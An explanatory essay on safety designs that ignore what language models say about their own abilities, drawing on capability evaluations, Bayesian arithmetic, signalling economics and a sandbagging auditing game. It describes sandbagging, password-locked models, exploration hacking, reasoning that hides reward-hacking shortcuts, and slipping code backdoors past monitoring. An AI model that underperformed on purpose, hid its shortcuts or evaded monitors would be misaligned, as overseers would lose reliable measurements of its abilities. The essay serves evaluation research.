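# Safety designs that ignore what a model says about its own abilities

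## Capabilities, self-reports and what it means to ignore them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, will answer questions about themselves, such as whether they can translate Finnish or break into a bank's network. A self-report is a model's statement about itself, here mainly about what it can or cannot do. Some safety designs ignore self-reports. They measure a model's abilities by other means, remove an ability without checking whether the model has it, or take precautions as if it did.

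Suppose a developer has to decide, before releasing a new model, whether it could seriously help a person with little training make a biological weapon. A tester asks the model, which replies that it lacks the laboratory knowledge and could not help much. Ordinary safeguards are enough if the reply is true, but if it is false, they leave that help available to anyone with an account.

Developers usually test what a model can do rather than ask it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on practice among the industry body's member AI companies, describes the usual methods. A developer can compare the new model's test scores with those of an older model already judged safe, or test for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as laboratory technique. The most expensive method is to have novices work through a simulated part of an attack,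 some with the model and some without it. Even this may be inconclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

### Capability, and the words that go with it

A capability is what a model can do if it tries under favourable conditions, while a propensity is what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains. A thousand refusals would be good evidence about that model's propensity but poor evidence about its capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists mixing propensity with capability, or with refusal mechanisms, among the common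 faults of propensity tests.

The meaning of "trying" is less obvious for a computer program. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) define capability without referring to intentions. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (such as a way of phrasing the prompt or sampling the output), it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. To test whether an output is directed at X, they propose checking that it changes when the input changes in ways that matter for the task, and stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't.

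If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to print 57 for every question also gets this sum right, but it still prints 57 when the numbers change, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Under this scheme, the evaluator discards every output that was not an attempt at the task and judges the model on the rest.

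The definition also makes sense of safety training. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers. Harding and Sharadin give reasons to think that this changes how often a model tries to do harmful things far more than whether it succeeds when it tries. The training alters the model relatively little, a bit of further training undoes it, and clever prompts get around it. Their account is harder to apply in an extreme case. If training worked so well that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They treat that case as hypothetical for now and suggest an amendment to cover it.

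A capability is defined by what a model can do under favourable conditions, so testers have to supply those conditions. They do this through elicitation, which is prompting, tool support or training meant to bring out the model's best performance. For example, they might give a model a few worked examples and a calculator before a physics test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation mattered more on certain tasks than differences between model versions. On this view, a capability claim that doesn't say how the testers elicited it is only a claim about one test set-up.

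One way to elicit an ability is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few hundred solved chemistry problems. Since this training could teach the model the skill, later success may not show that the model already had it. Harding and Sharadin argue that the amount of training matters. If very little is enough, that is indirect evidence that the model had the ability all along.

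Sandbagging is performing below one's true ability in a test so that the ability is underestimated. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions from one that holds back effort on work such as security review. A model that falsely denies having an ability is an example of the first kind.

To study sandbagging, researchers build model organisms, which are models they train to have a known fault so they can test methods of finding it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used password-locked models, which underperform unless the input contains a particular cue, the password. Each model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, the difference had to be statistically significant, and the password could not hint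 at how to solve the task. The researchers therefore knew what the models could really do, unlike an evaluator testing an ordinary new model.

The results of this testing may end up in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that a model would need both great stealth and an understanding of its own situation to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, and that this model lacked at least one of the two. The reviewers note that the argument depends heavily on behavioural tests, as claims of inability usually do.

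### Kinds of self-report

A model can make different kinds of statements about itself, such as "I cannot help much with that," and some kinds are easier to check than others.

A model makes a forecast before it attempts a task. For example, it puts its chance of solving a programming problem at 80%, and then the evaluator runs the problem. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, collected forecasts of this kind and also had models revise them partway through longer tasks. Evaluators can score a set of forecasts for calibration, which is whether tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time, and for discrimination, which is whether the model gives higher confidence to the tasks it will solve than to those it will fail.

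A model makes a judgement after the task. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), the model is given an expert-level question and then asked, in a separate turn, to say yes or no to whether it could have answered correctly. The judgement counts as accurate if it matches the outcome. If the model has already attempted the question, it can use that attempt as evidence, which a model forecasting its performance cannot do.

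The denial in the opening case is a general claim. It covers every prompt, every tool and every amount of further training, so even many failures cannot quite prove it, and a single success refutes it. A general claim would be the most useful kind for a release decision, but models can be poor at identifying their limits in general terms. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. This was partly due to the request itself, since whoever writes such a question normally has to know the answer, but none of the models pointed this out.

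*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) distinguishes reports about behaviour from reports about internal states, such as "I am unsure" or "I recognise this as a test". An evaluator can compare a report about behaviour with what the model does. In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a small problem would call one of Python's built-in functions, but it did so in only one sample out of five. A report such as "I am unsure" can't be checked so simply. An evaluator would want to know whether it is grounded, meaning that the internal state caused the report.

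Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and unprompted remarks about their abilities turn up in it, such as "I don't know this reaction, so I'll guess." These remarks may be more candid than replies to direct questions, but the same training shaped both. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to underperform, like theirs, can do so without writing out a plan, so reading their reasoning will not catch them.

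### Believing, disbelieving and giving no weight

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the model could give serious help with the weapon, and the model then denies that it could. A developer who believes the denial might lower that estimate to 10%. Doing so assumes that the model knows what it can do and will report what it knows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a similar objection to questionnaires that ask models how they would behave.

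A more suspicious developer might raise the estimate to 70%, because a dangerous model would deny being dangerous. This developer distrusts the reply but still treats it as evidence, since denials that always meant "yes" would be as informative as honest answers. The rule also works badly for harmless models, whose truthful denials would count against them, and a model able to anticipate the rule could get around it by admitting everything.

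The third attitude is to keep the estimate at 40%. A model with the capability might be just as likely to deny having it as a model without it, and if so, the denial is no reason to change the estimate. Taken strictly, an admission would not change the estimate either. Only this third attitude is the subject here, and it does not require anyone to think that the model is lying.

A developer that ignores what a model says about its own abilities must still decide how to handle them, with one less source of evidence. Safety designs for this situation fall into three families. The first measures the capability without relying on the model's word, for example by fine-tuning the model on correct answers and testing it again. The second removes the capability without checking whether it is present, through unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a finished model)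 or ablation (removing or disabling part of the model's internal computation). "Unconditional ablation" describes a removal that goes ahead whatever the model says about itself, though it is not an established term. The third assumes that the capability is present and sets safeguards accordingly, much as the companies did in 2025 when their tests could not rule out that a model could help novices.

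### Refusals, wrong answers and scores

A workable way to tell a self-report from ordinary behaviour is to ask whether the evaluator's conclusion depends on the model's statement about itself being true. If a model denies any knowledge of virology and then correctly explains how to fix a failed cell culture, the explanation is evidence of skill, and the evaluator can grade it without considering the denial.

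Refusals are harder to classify because "I can't help with that" sounds like a statement about ability but usually expresses a rule, as when a bank clerk "can't" discuss another customer's account. Read that way, a refusal is not a self-report about capability, but a tester who marks it as a failure treats it as one. Under Harding and Sharadin's scheme, a refusal is a non-attempt and isn't counted. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more practical remedy, in which developers keep versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions, for testing only, so that the questions get a real attempt.

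A model that picks the wrong reagent in a test has made a claim about chemistry, not about itself, so its answer is not a self-report by the criterion above. But concluding that the model does not know the right answer requires assuming that it was trying to answer correctly, and the main evidence for that is also the model's behaviour. A test score records whether a model shows a capability, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls performance and separates from competence, or having the capability.

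A model's wrong answers can sometimes reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from the tests psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right, give or take four or five. A score of 8 is almost impossible by luck, so whoever gets it must have known many of the right answers and avoided them. But a model can underperform without avoiding the right answers. When told to do badly, the small models in that study favoured certain answer positions instead.

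A model can also underperform without scheming. Taylor and colleagues name two ways developers might cause this by accident. Shallow unlearning can hide a capability it was supposed to remove, and training a model against open refusals can make it quietly do worse instead of refusing.

Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. If a model reliably solves new problems of some kind and has not memorised the answers, it has the ability to do so, whether or not anyone trusts it. A model that fails may lack the ability, be badly prompted or be holding back. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusal or sandbagging. Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is trying helps with crude cases, such as a model that gives the same answer to every question. But a model would probably pass if it imitated a weaker one well, making the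 same kinds of mistakes and responding sensibly to every change in the question. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone cannot always show what an output was aimed at, and that evaluators may have to examine the model's internals. A developer who discounts the denial in the opening case because the model might be hiding something has the same reason to discount a low score on the virology test.

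## Why a model's statement about its abilities may carry no information

A statement is evidence for a claim only if someone is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. A fishmonger who says every morning that the fish is fresh may often be right, but customers learn nothing from it, because he would say the same about old fish. A model's denial that it has some ability could be uninformative for the same reason. The model may not know what it can do, it may know and have a reason not to say, or its training may have fixed what it says about itself regardless of the facts. A developer who cannot tell which of these is true cannot tell how much evidence the denial provides, which is the argument for giving it no weight.

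### How far a denial should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

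Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can do some dangerous task. Models that can't do it deny the ability 60% of the time, and otherwise hedge or falsely claim to have it. Models that can do it and are honest still deny it 10% of the time, by mistake. The likelihood ratio of a denial is 10/60, or 1/6, so a denial lowers the odds from 1/4 to 1/24. The denial is very informative, because it reduces the chance that the model can do the task from 20% to 4%.

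Now suppose that half of the capable models would always deny the ability, while the other half are honest as before. Capable models then deny it 55% of the time, the average of 100% and 10%. The likelihood ratio rises to 55/60, and the same denial lowers the developer's estimate from 20% to only about 18.6%. The result depends heavily on how common these constant deniers are:

| Share of capable models that always deny | Chance of the capability after a denial |
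|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 7.3% |
| 1 in 4 | 11.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 18.6% |
| 5 in 9 | 20.0% |

At five in nine, capable and incapable models deny the ability equally often, so a denial isn't evidence either way. Beyond that point, a denial would be slight evidence that the model is capable. Asking again doesn't help much, since a model with a fixed answer will repeat it.

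Few people would dispute the rule, but it doesn't show that all self-reports are uninformative. The rates in the example are invented, and real ones must differ from question to question. A model's denial that it speaks Finnish could be good evidence even if its denial that it can help with a weapon is not.

### Models that do not know what they can do

Most of the text a model learns from predates the model, and what that text says about language models often describes weaker ones. A new model might therefore report its predecessors' limits as its own. It also has little basis for judging what it could do with better tools or further training, although a general denial that it has an ability covers those cases too. If a model has no information about whether it can do something, it will give the same answer whether or not it can, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

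It is extreme to assume that a model knows nothing about its own abilities, though. The models in Barkan's study were overconfident about tasks they had not yet tried, but most did better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve. A denial from an overconfident model may even be more informative than usual. If incapable models deny having an ability only 20% of the time, and capable models deny it 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/10, and a denial lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to 2.4%.

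The models in Barkan's study judged specific tasks they could read. A developer worried about weapons wants to know about a whole field of tasks, including ones nobody has written down. A model's ignorance of its own abilities is a better reason to doubt what it says about a whole field than what it says about a single programming problem.

### Models with a reason to deny it

A model would have a reason to hide an ability if admitting it led to restrictions that interfered with its goals. There may also be simpler reasons. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggests in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that models develop something like the idea of a grading authority and orient themselves around it, even outside training. Such a model might deny having a dangerous skill just because graders tend to like that answer.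 This is one researcher's interpretation, and the episode is not about self-reports of ability.

For most models and most questions, nobody has shown any motive to deceive. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make this objection to research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, by researchers who relied on anecdotes and badly wanted the apes to succeed. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, he found that the humans had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues consider the evidence on AI scheming too weak for strong claims either way.

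Two of the experiments involve sandbagging. In one, the researchers told the model to give a wrong answer whenever a correct one might provide dangerous information. In the other, they gave the model the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. That model scored lower with the warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The first model was following an instruction, and the researchers had given the second a goal and a threat to that goal, so neither result shows that a model would hide an ability without such prompting.

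A threat alone may not be enough to make a model underperform. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave three models from 2024 a file stating that scores above 50% would trigger unlearning, and a second version stating that low scores would. Across four tests, each model's score differed by less than five percentage points between the two versions.

Chaudhary then had another model rewrite the warning repeatedly to make it more alarming. The final versions included invented testimonials from models that had supposedly lost their abilities, and they reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on simple arithmetic from 97.8% to 4%. The effect was much weaker on harder material. On 78% of the questions it normally got right in a test of science and mathematics knowledge, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would choose a wrong answer and then submitted the right one.

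Chaudhary believes that the models were reasoning strategically rather than just following the prompt. The main evidence is that replacing a model's reasoning with the reasoning it had written when given the harmless file restored the correct answer in 99.3% of cases. But the substituted reasoning came from a correct solution, so the recovery is little evidence of why the model went wrong. The models may just have been suggestible, since they failed after reading a long and frightening document written to make them fail.

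If constant deniers are as rare as these results suggest, the top rows of the table apply and a denial keeps most of its value as evidence. But what matters is how common they are among models that have the dangerous ability. These will tend to be the newest and strongest models, and three models from 2024 are a poor guide to them. Researchers also recognised much of the underperformance because the models wrote about it openly, so a model that was better at concealment would be missing from the evidence. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in principle, partly because human writing contains a lot of deception that a model could copy. Their objection is much stronger against distrust of self-reports in general than against distrust of denials about weapons, because a model has no obvious reason to hide an ability such as speaking Finnish.

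### What a biased source can still convey

Even a model with a reason to distort the truth might convey some information. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that people can send without effort or penalty and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what a receiver can learn from such messages when the sender has private information and the receiver's decision affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the message reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

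Suppose a model's skill at a dangerous task is somewhere between 0 and 100, and the developer considers every value equally likely. The developer's ideal safeguard level equals the model's skill, so a skill of 60 calls for safeguards of 60. The model's ideal level is 10 points lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal level. If the developer took exact numbers at face value, a model with a skill of 60 would report 50 to get its ideal safeguards, so the developer can't rely on exact reports.

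A vaguer message can carry information. Suppose the model reports only whether its skill is above or below 70, and the developer responds with safeguards of 85 or 35, the middle of each range. A model with a skill of 80 prefers safeguards of 70, so it truthfully reports the higher range, because 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is. A model with a skill of 65 prefers safeguards of 55, so it truthfully reports the lower range. If the model preferred safeguards 25 or more points looser than the developer did, even this arrangement would fail, and the model's messages would carry no information.

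The model at 80 is truthful because safeguards of 35 would be too loose even for its own purposes. A model whose goal is to have as few safeguards as possible has no such reason to tell the truth. If the developer believed denials, this model would deny having the skill whether or not it had it, so the developer has no grounds for believing them.

Lying can also carry a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives the example of random tax audits, which catch some of the people who misreport. In the paper's model, messages get closer to the truth as the penalty for lying grows. A developer might similarly check some of an AI model's claims about itself and train against the false ones. But however large the penalty, senders with different private information still converge on the most favourable messages. For an AI model trying to look harmless, the most favourable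 message would be a flat denial that it has the ability in question.

These results assume a sender that knows the truth and chooses its words to get what it wants. Language models may not fit that description. The results suggest how much information a scheming model's denial would carry, but they are not evidence that any particular model is scheming.

### Answers that training has fixed

A denial can also carry no information when there is no motive to deceive. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer modest replies to questions about weapons. After enough training, models with the dangerous skill and models without it might both deny having it 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a denial leaves the developer's 20% estimate unchanged.

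In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which rewards changed what a model disclosed. A penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

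Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty could affect the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. During training, the model wrote less about shortcuts but apparently took more of them, since features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which points to the penalty as the cause of the decline.

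This result concerns a model's failure to mention what it was doing, not its answers to questions about what it could do. Its reasoning also remained somewhat informative, since it still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run. But the same mechanism could plausibly affect self-reports of ability. A penalty made the model disclose its shortcuts less often without making the shortcuts rarer, and a penalty on admitting to dangerous knowledge could make a model admit to it less often without removing the knowledge.

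Not all training has this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* separates rewards that conflict with readable reasoning from rewards that are "orthogonal" to it or "aligned" with it. In one of its experiments, a penalty for length led a model tracking a series of coin flips to use abbreviations that an outside reader could no longer interpret with confidence. By the same logic, training on chemistry problems need not affect what a model reports about its chemistry ability, and rewarding accurate self-reports could improve them. The premise about training is therefore strongest for subjects on which developers have trained models to give a particular kind of answer, which probably include weapons.

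### Telling the cases apart

A model that says "I lack the laboratory knowledge to help" may be right about itself, mistaken, hiding something, or repeating what it has learned to say regardless of its abilities. The obvious way to tell these apart is to read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the chance to do this "new and fragile", and it may already be shrinking. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

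Developers may also damage this evidence without noticing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. It warns that a developer who reads the affected reasoning could mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an innocent error, and that later models whose training starts from that reasoning could partly inherit the habit. Questioning the model directly may not reveal sandbagging either, since the sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues built incriminated themselves no more often than benign ones did. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claims that the company's models were weak at complex deception, then considers whether deception could have distorted that finding.

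A denial is weaker evidence when the developer can't tell the cases apart, but it still carries some information. Suppose the developer in the earlier example thinks it equally likely that none of the capable models always deny and that half of them do. The average share is one in four, and a denial lowers the estimate from 20% to about 12%. People similarly give some weight to rumours and anonymous tips even when they are unsure of the source.

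The average is hard to choose. Researchers can measure how often models deny an ability when the truth is already known, as with password-locked models, but they can't be sure the rates will hold for a new model with a new and dangerous skill. If the developer can say only that the share is between zero and half, the estimate after a denial could be anything from 4% to 18.6%. Someone planning for the worst case would use 18.6%, which is close to the original 20%.

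Ignoring the denial keeps the estimate at 20%, which is never too low as long as no more than five in nine capable models always deny. This argument for giving denials no weight holds even if they carry some information. It assumes only that developers don't know how much, and that they would rather overestimate a danger than underestimate it. That preference is reasonable when the ability involves weapons, but excessive when it is something like speaking Finnish.

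### What a model can and cannot prove

A model can show what it can do as well as describe it. A second line of work in economics deals with evidence that people can withhold but cannot fake. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know more about a product than their buyers do. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that anything a salesman leaves out is unfavourable.

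Five used cars have inspection certificates with grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The sellers can hide their certificates but can't forge them. If everyone hides them, buyers will pay for an average car, a 3, so the owners of the 4 and the 5 can do better by showing theirs. The remaining three cars average 2, so the owner of the 3 shows its certificate too. The last two then average 1.5, which gives the owner of the 2 the same reason to show its certificate. Only the worst car's certificate stays hidden, and buyers can infer that its grade is 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

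Unravelling should work for abilities that a model benefits from having. If a company is choosing a model to translate its manuals into Finnish, a good model can translate a page, and the company can reasonably assume that a model that produces no translation is not much use.

The process fails for dangerous abilities because the favourable fact is an inability, which a model can't certify. A model can prove that it knows how to repair a failed cell culture by explaining the repair, but it can't prove that it doesn't know, since a model that was holding back could fail in the same way. Harmless models therefore can't set themselves apart, and the process never gets past its first step. A missing certificate counts against a car seller because an honest seller could have produced one, but a model's denial doesn't count against it in the same way. The process can also fail because of ignorance.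 If buyers suspect that some sellers never had their cars inspected, the owner of a bad car can hide among them, and a model that conceals a skill can likewise hide among models that don't know what they can do.

Admissions differ from denials because the tester can check them by asking the model to do the task in a safe setting. If the model succeeds, its statement no longer matters, and if it fails, the tester has lost little. The admission alone is still weak evidence. In the example where half the capable models always deny the ability, capable models admit it 45% of the time. If every incapable model that doesn't deny the ability claims to have it, incapable models claim it 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 45/40, so an admission raises the estimate from 20% to only about 22%.

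A successful demonstration shows only that a model can do one task under one set of conditions. Developers can also sometimes prove that a model lacks an ability. For example, they can be certain that a model that accepts only text can't read an X-ray image, because they know how the model is built. The model's own statement that it can't read X-rays adds nothing to that certainty.

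## Measuring what a model can do without asking it

A developer who gives a model's denials no weight still has to find out what the model can do. An ordinary test may not settle this, because a model can deliberately score low as easily as it can falsely deny an ability. In worst-case elicitation, testers try to get around this problem by doing everything they can to raise the model's performance on a dangerous task. They then argue that the result is an upper bound, meaning that the model will not do better once it is in use.

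### From a test score to an upper bound

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write its code but worries that it might insert backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let an intruder in. The company first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors per month that get past its checks. It can't observe that number in advance, so it builds a proxy task, a set of programming problems in which the model has to insert a backdoor while the company's monitoring is running. Then it elicits the model's best performance on them.

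The last step is to extrapolate from the proxy to the real work. If the best version of the model gets a backdoor past the monitoring in 2 attempts out of 1,000, and the agent will do 5,000 coding tasks a month, the company should expect no more than about 10 undetected backdoors a month, even if the agent tries every time. If backdoors are twice as likely to get past the monitoring in the company's real code as in the proxy, the figure is 20, so a careful company would leave a margin for error.

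Testers who try to elicit dangerous help from a model can stand in for a person who wants to misuse it. How well their results bound what that person could get depends on how their labour and skill compare with the person's. If a hundred full-time contractors fail to get dangerous help out of a model, that is good evidence that a lone terrorist would fail too, since the terrorist has less time and probably less skill. Failure by a weaker team would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model gave more help with chemistry to users who had more expertise and put more work into elicitation.

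A bound of this kind also goes out of date when somebody publishes a better technique. The developer can repeat the tests with that technique if the model has stayed on its servers. But if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, no team can try everything that other people will try on it over the following years.

Something in deployment, such as a real customer's files, might trigger behaviour that never appeared in a test. Testers can't reproduce every such cue, so they can also use elicitation to try to build a version of the model that always performs at its best, and measure that version instead.

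How much the two arguments matter depends on the danger. A model that hides its knowledge of virology from a skilled team for months will probably hide it from a novice too. Its sandbagging makes misuse more likely mainly if some users can overcome it, for example by fine-tuning the model, or if the model treats some users differently from the testers. The coding agent could be dangerous even if no user can draw out its hidden skill, because it could use that skill on its own.

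### When fine-tuning gives a bound

The easiest way to elicit a model's abilities is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer everything. This works well against a general reluctance to do harmful things, because that reluctance appears throughout training and the developer can train against it. It works badly when a model underperforms on only a few important tasks, which the training may never cover.

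Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert testing on biological and chemical weapons. Even that version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The company expected the helpful-only version and the finished model to have similar abilities, but did not compare them directly.

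A more demanding method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and then test it on similar problems it wasn't trained on. Training favors outputs that score better, so it should push the model away from deliberately bad answers if they score worse than good ones. Concluding that the trained model is doing its best depends on three premises, each of which can fail.

**The underperformance has to show up in training.** Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on all ten, the problem will appear in training. If it underperforms on only one, such as evading a monitor, there is an even chance that this task is in the test half and the problem never appears in training. Developers may make this more likely to be missed by keeping the two halves dissimilar, which they do to avoid teaching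 the skill they want to measure. A model might also notice that a demonstration contains text it would not have written, and do its best only then.

**Bad answers have to score worse than good ones.** If a model is trained on demonstrations, the demonstrator has to be at least as good as the model could be. Human experts may not be good enough, or their methods may not suit a model. On one set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, and an agent that copied the experts' habits could do worse than before. If people grade the model's own attempts instead, they have to be able to tell its best work from work that is only acceptable.

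**The training has to remove the underperformance.** Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Very rare underperformance barely lowers the model's training score, so training may not remove it, yet one rare success could be enough to cause a disaster. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, has the further weakness that there is nothing to reward if the model never makes a good one. When a model deliberately avoids making good attempts, researchers call it "exploration hacking". People can sometimes counter it by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it.

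There is also reason to expect the training to work, because training a model not to underperform is a much simpler change than teaching it virology. Developers already know that a few examples are enough to stop a model refusing requests. A few might also be enough to stop it sandbagging, though this needs to be tested.

### Experiments with password-locked models

In 2024, researchers began using password-locked models to check whether an elicitation method could reach the unlocked score without the password. In the early experiments, fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations usually recovered the hidden ability, and training on one subject often recovered it in others. Reinforcement learning also worked, except when the locked model was so weak that it hardly ever produced a good attempt. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Hofstätter and colleagues also recovered hidden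 abilities with a small amount of fine-tuning.

The people running these experiments knew which models they had locked, but the testers in the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025 did not.

### The auditing game

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a similarly sized blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, assign each benign model no more than 50%, and back its accusations with evidence a referee could follow. The blue team could also compare the five models with a small model it knew was harmless.

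Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak only on the hacking challenges. Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign, although Baobab used too many double negatives and Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning.

In a practice round of 40 person-hours with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. It did much worse in the first phase of the real game, when it had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internals, but could not train them. It classified only one of five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would get two or three right on average. It correctly identified Oak as sandbagging, but it gave all three benign models a probability of sandbagging above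 90% and concluded that Cedar, the other sandbagging model, was the only one anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confident answers, but that doesn't explain why it misclassified so many models.

There were false alarms about both Yew and Baobab. Yew was a copy of the team's small, harmless comparison model, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to be more capable, so they found it suspicious that Yew kept repeating failed commands, and they put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. An AI tool that the team used to read transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as a sign that the model might be aiming for an unremarkable score.

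Prompting misled the team as well. The team tried a range of prompts, some with no obvious bearing on the tests, such as Bible verses, because a prompt that happened to unlock a sandbagging model might improve its performance much more than a benign model's. But benign models also improved, sometimes in response to irrelevant prompts, and different models responded to different prompts. When the team showed Maple an example of a winning game of tic-tac-toe, Maple's success rate rose from 5% to 48%. The opponent in that test always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example, but the team took the rise as strong evidence of sandbagging.

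The best method of the first phase was a set of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which the team had trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones but did not trust enough to use. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many of the tests, but they failed on Oak, and Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites findings that such probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another, which suggests that the difficulty is not limited to this game.

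### What happened when the testers did ask

The blue team questioned the sandbagging models directly, chatting with them and trying to manipulate them into admitting that they were holding back. This failed to expose the models, but it was only a small part of the team's work.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried a less direct approach. They had each model answer a test question and then write what the user would say next. A model that had just given a wrong answer on purpose might write a user who doubts it. A second model graded whether the imagined user sounded suspicious. The rate of suspicious users was similarly high for benign models and for models that underperformed on purpose, and it varied so much among benign models that the researchers could not say what a normal rate would be.

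This is good evidence that questioning can fail, but weaker evidence that sandbagging models lie when questioned. The red team had trained Cedar and Oak to underperform without reasoning about it, and the researchers acknowledge that the two models may not have known they were underperforming, in which case they had nothing to confess. A model that had reasoned that a low score would serve its goals might be easier to catch by asking, because it would have something to reveal, or harder, because it would have a reason to hide it.

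### One correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours, and this time it could train the models. For each test, it picked a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, reliably answered correctly and the model under study reliably got wrong. It trained the model on that single correct answer up to 64 times, tested it at several points during training, and kept the best result.

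Cedar's scores jumped, and the team correctly raised its probability for Cedar from 25% to 96%. It lowered its estimate for Maple to 49%, just inside the limit for a benign model, and continued to accuse Baobab and Yew. It had been right about Oak the first time but changed its mind. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on a hacking challenge, so it trained Oak on the other tests, saw no improvement in Oak's hacking, and cut its estimate from 93% to 49%. The team finished with two correct out of five.

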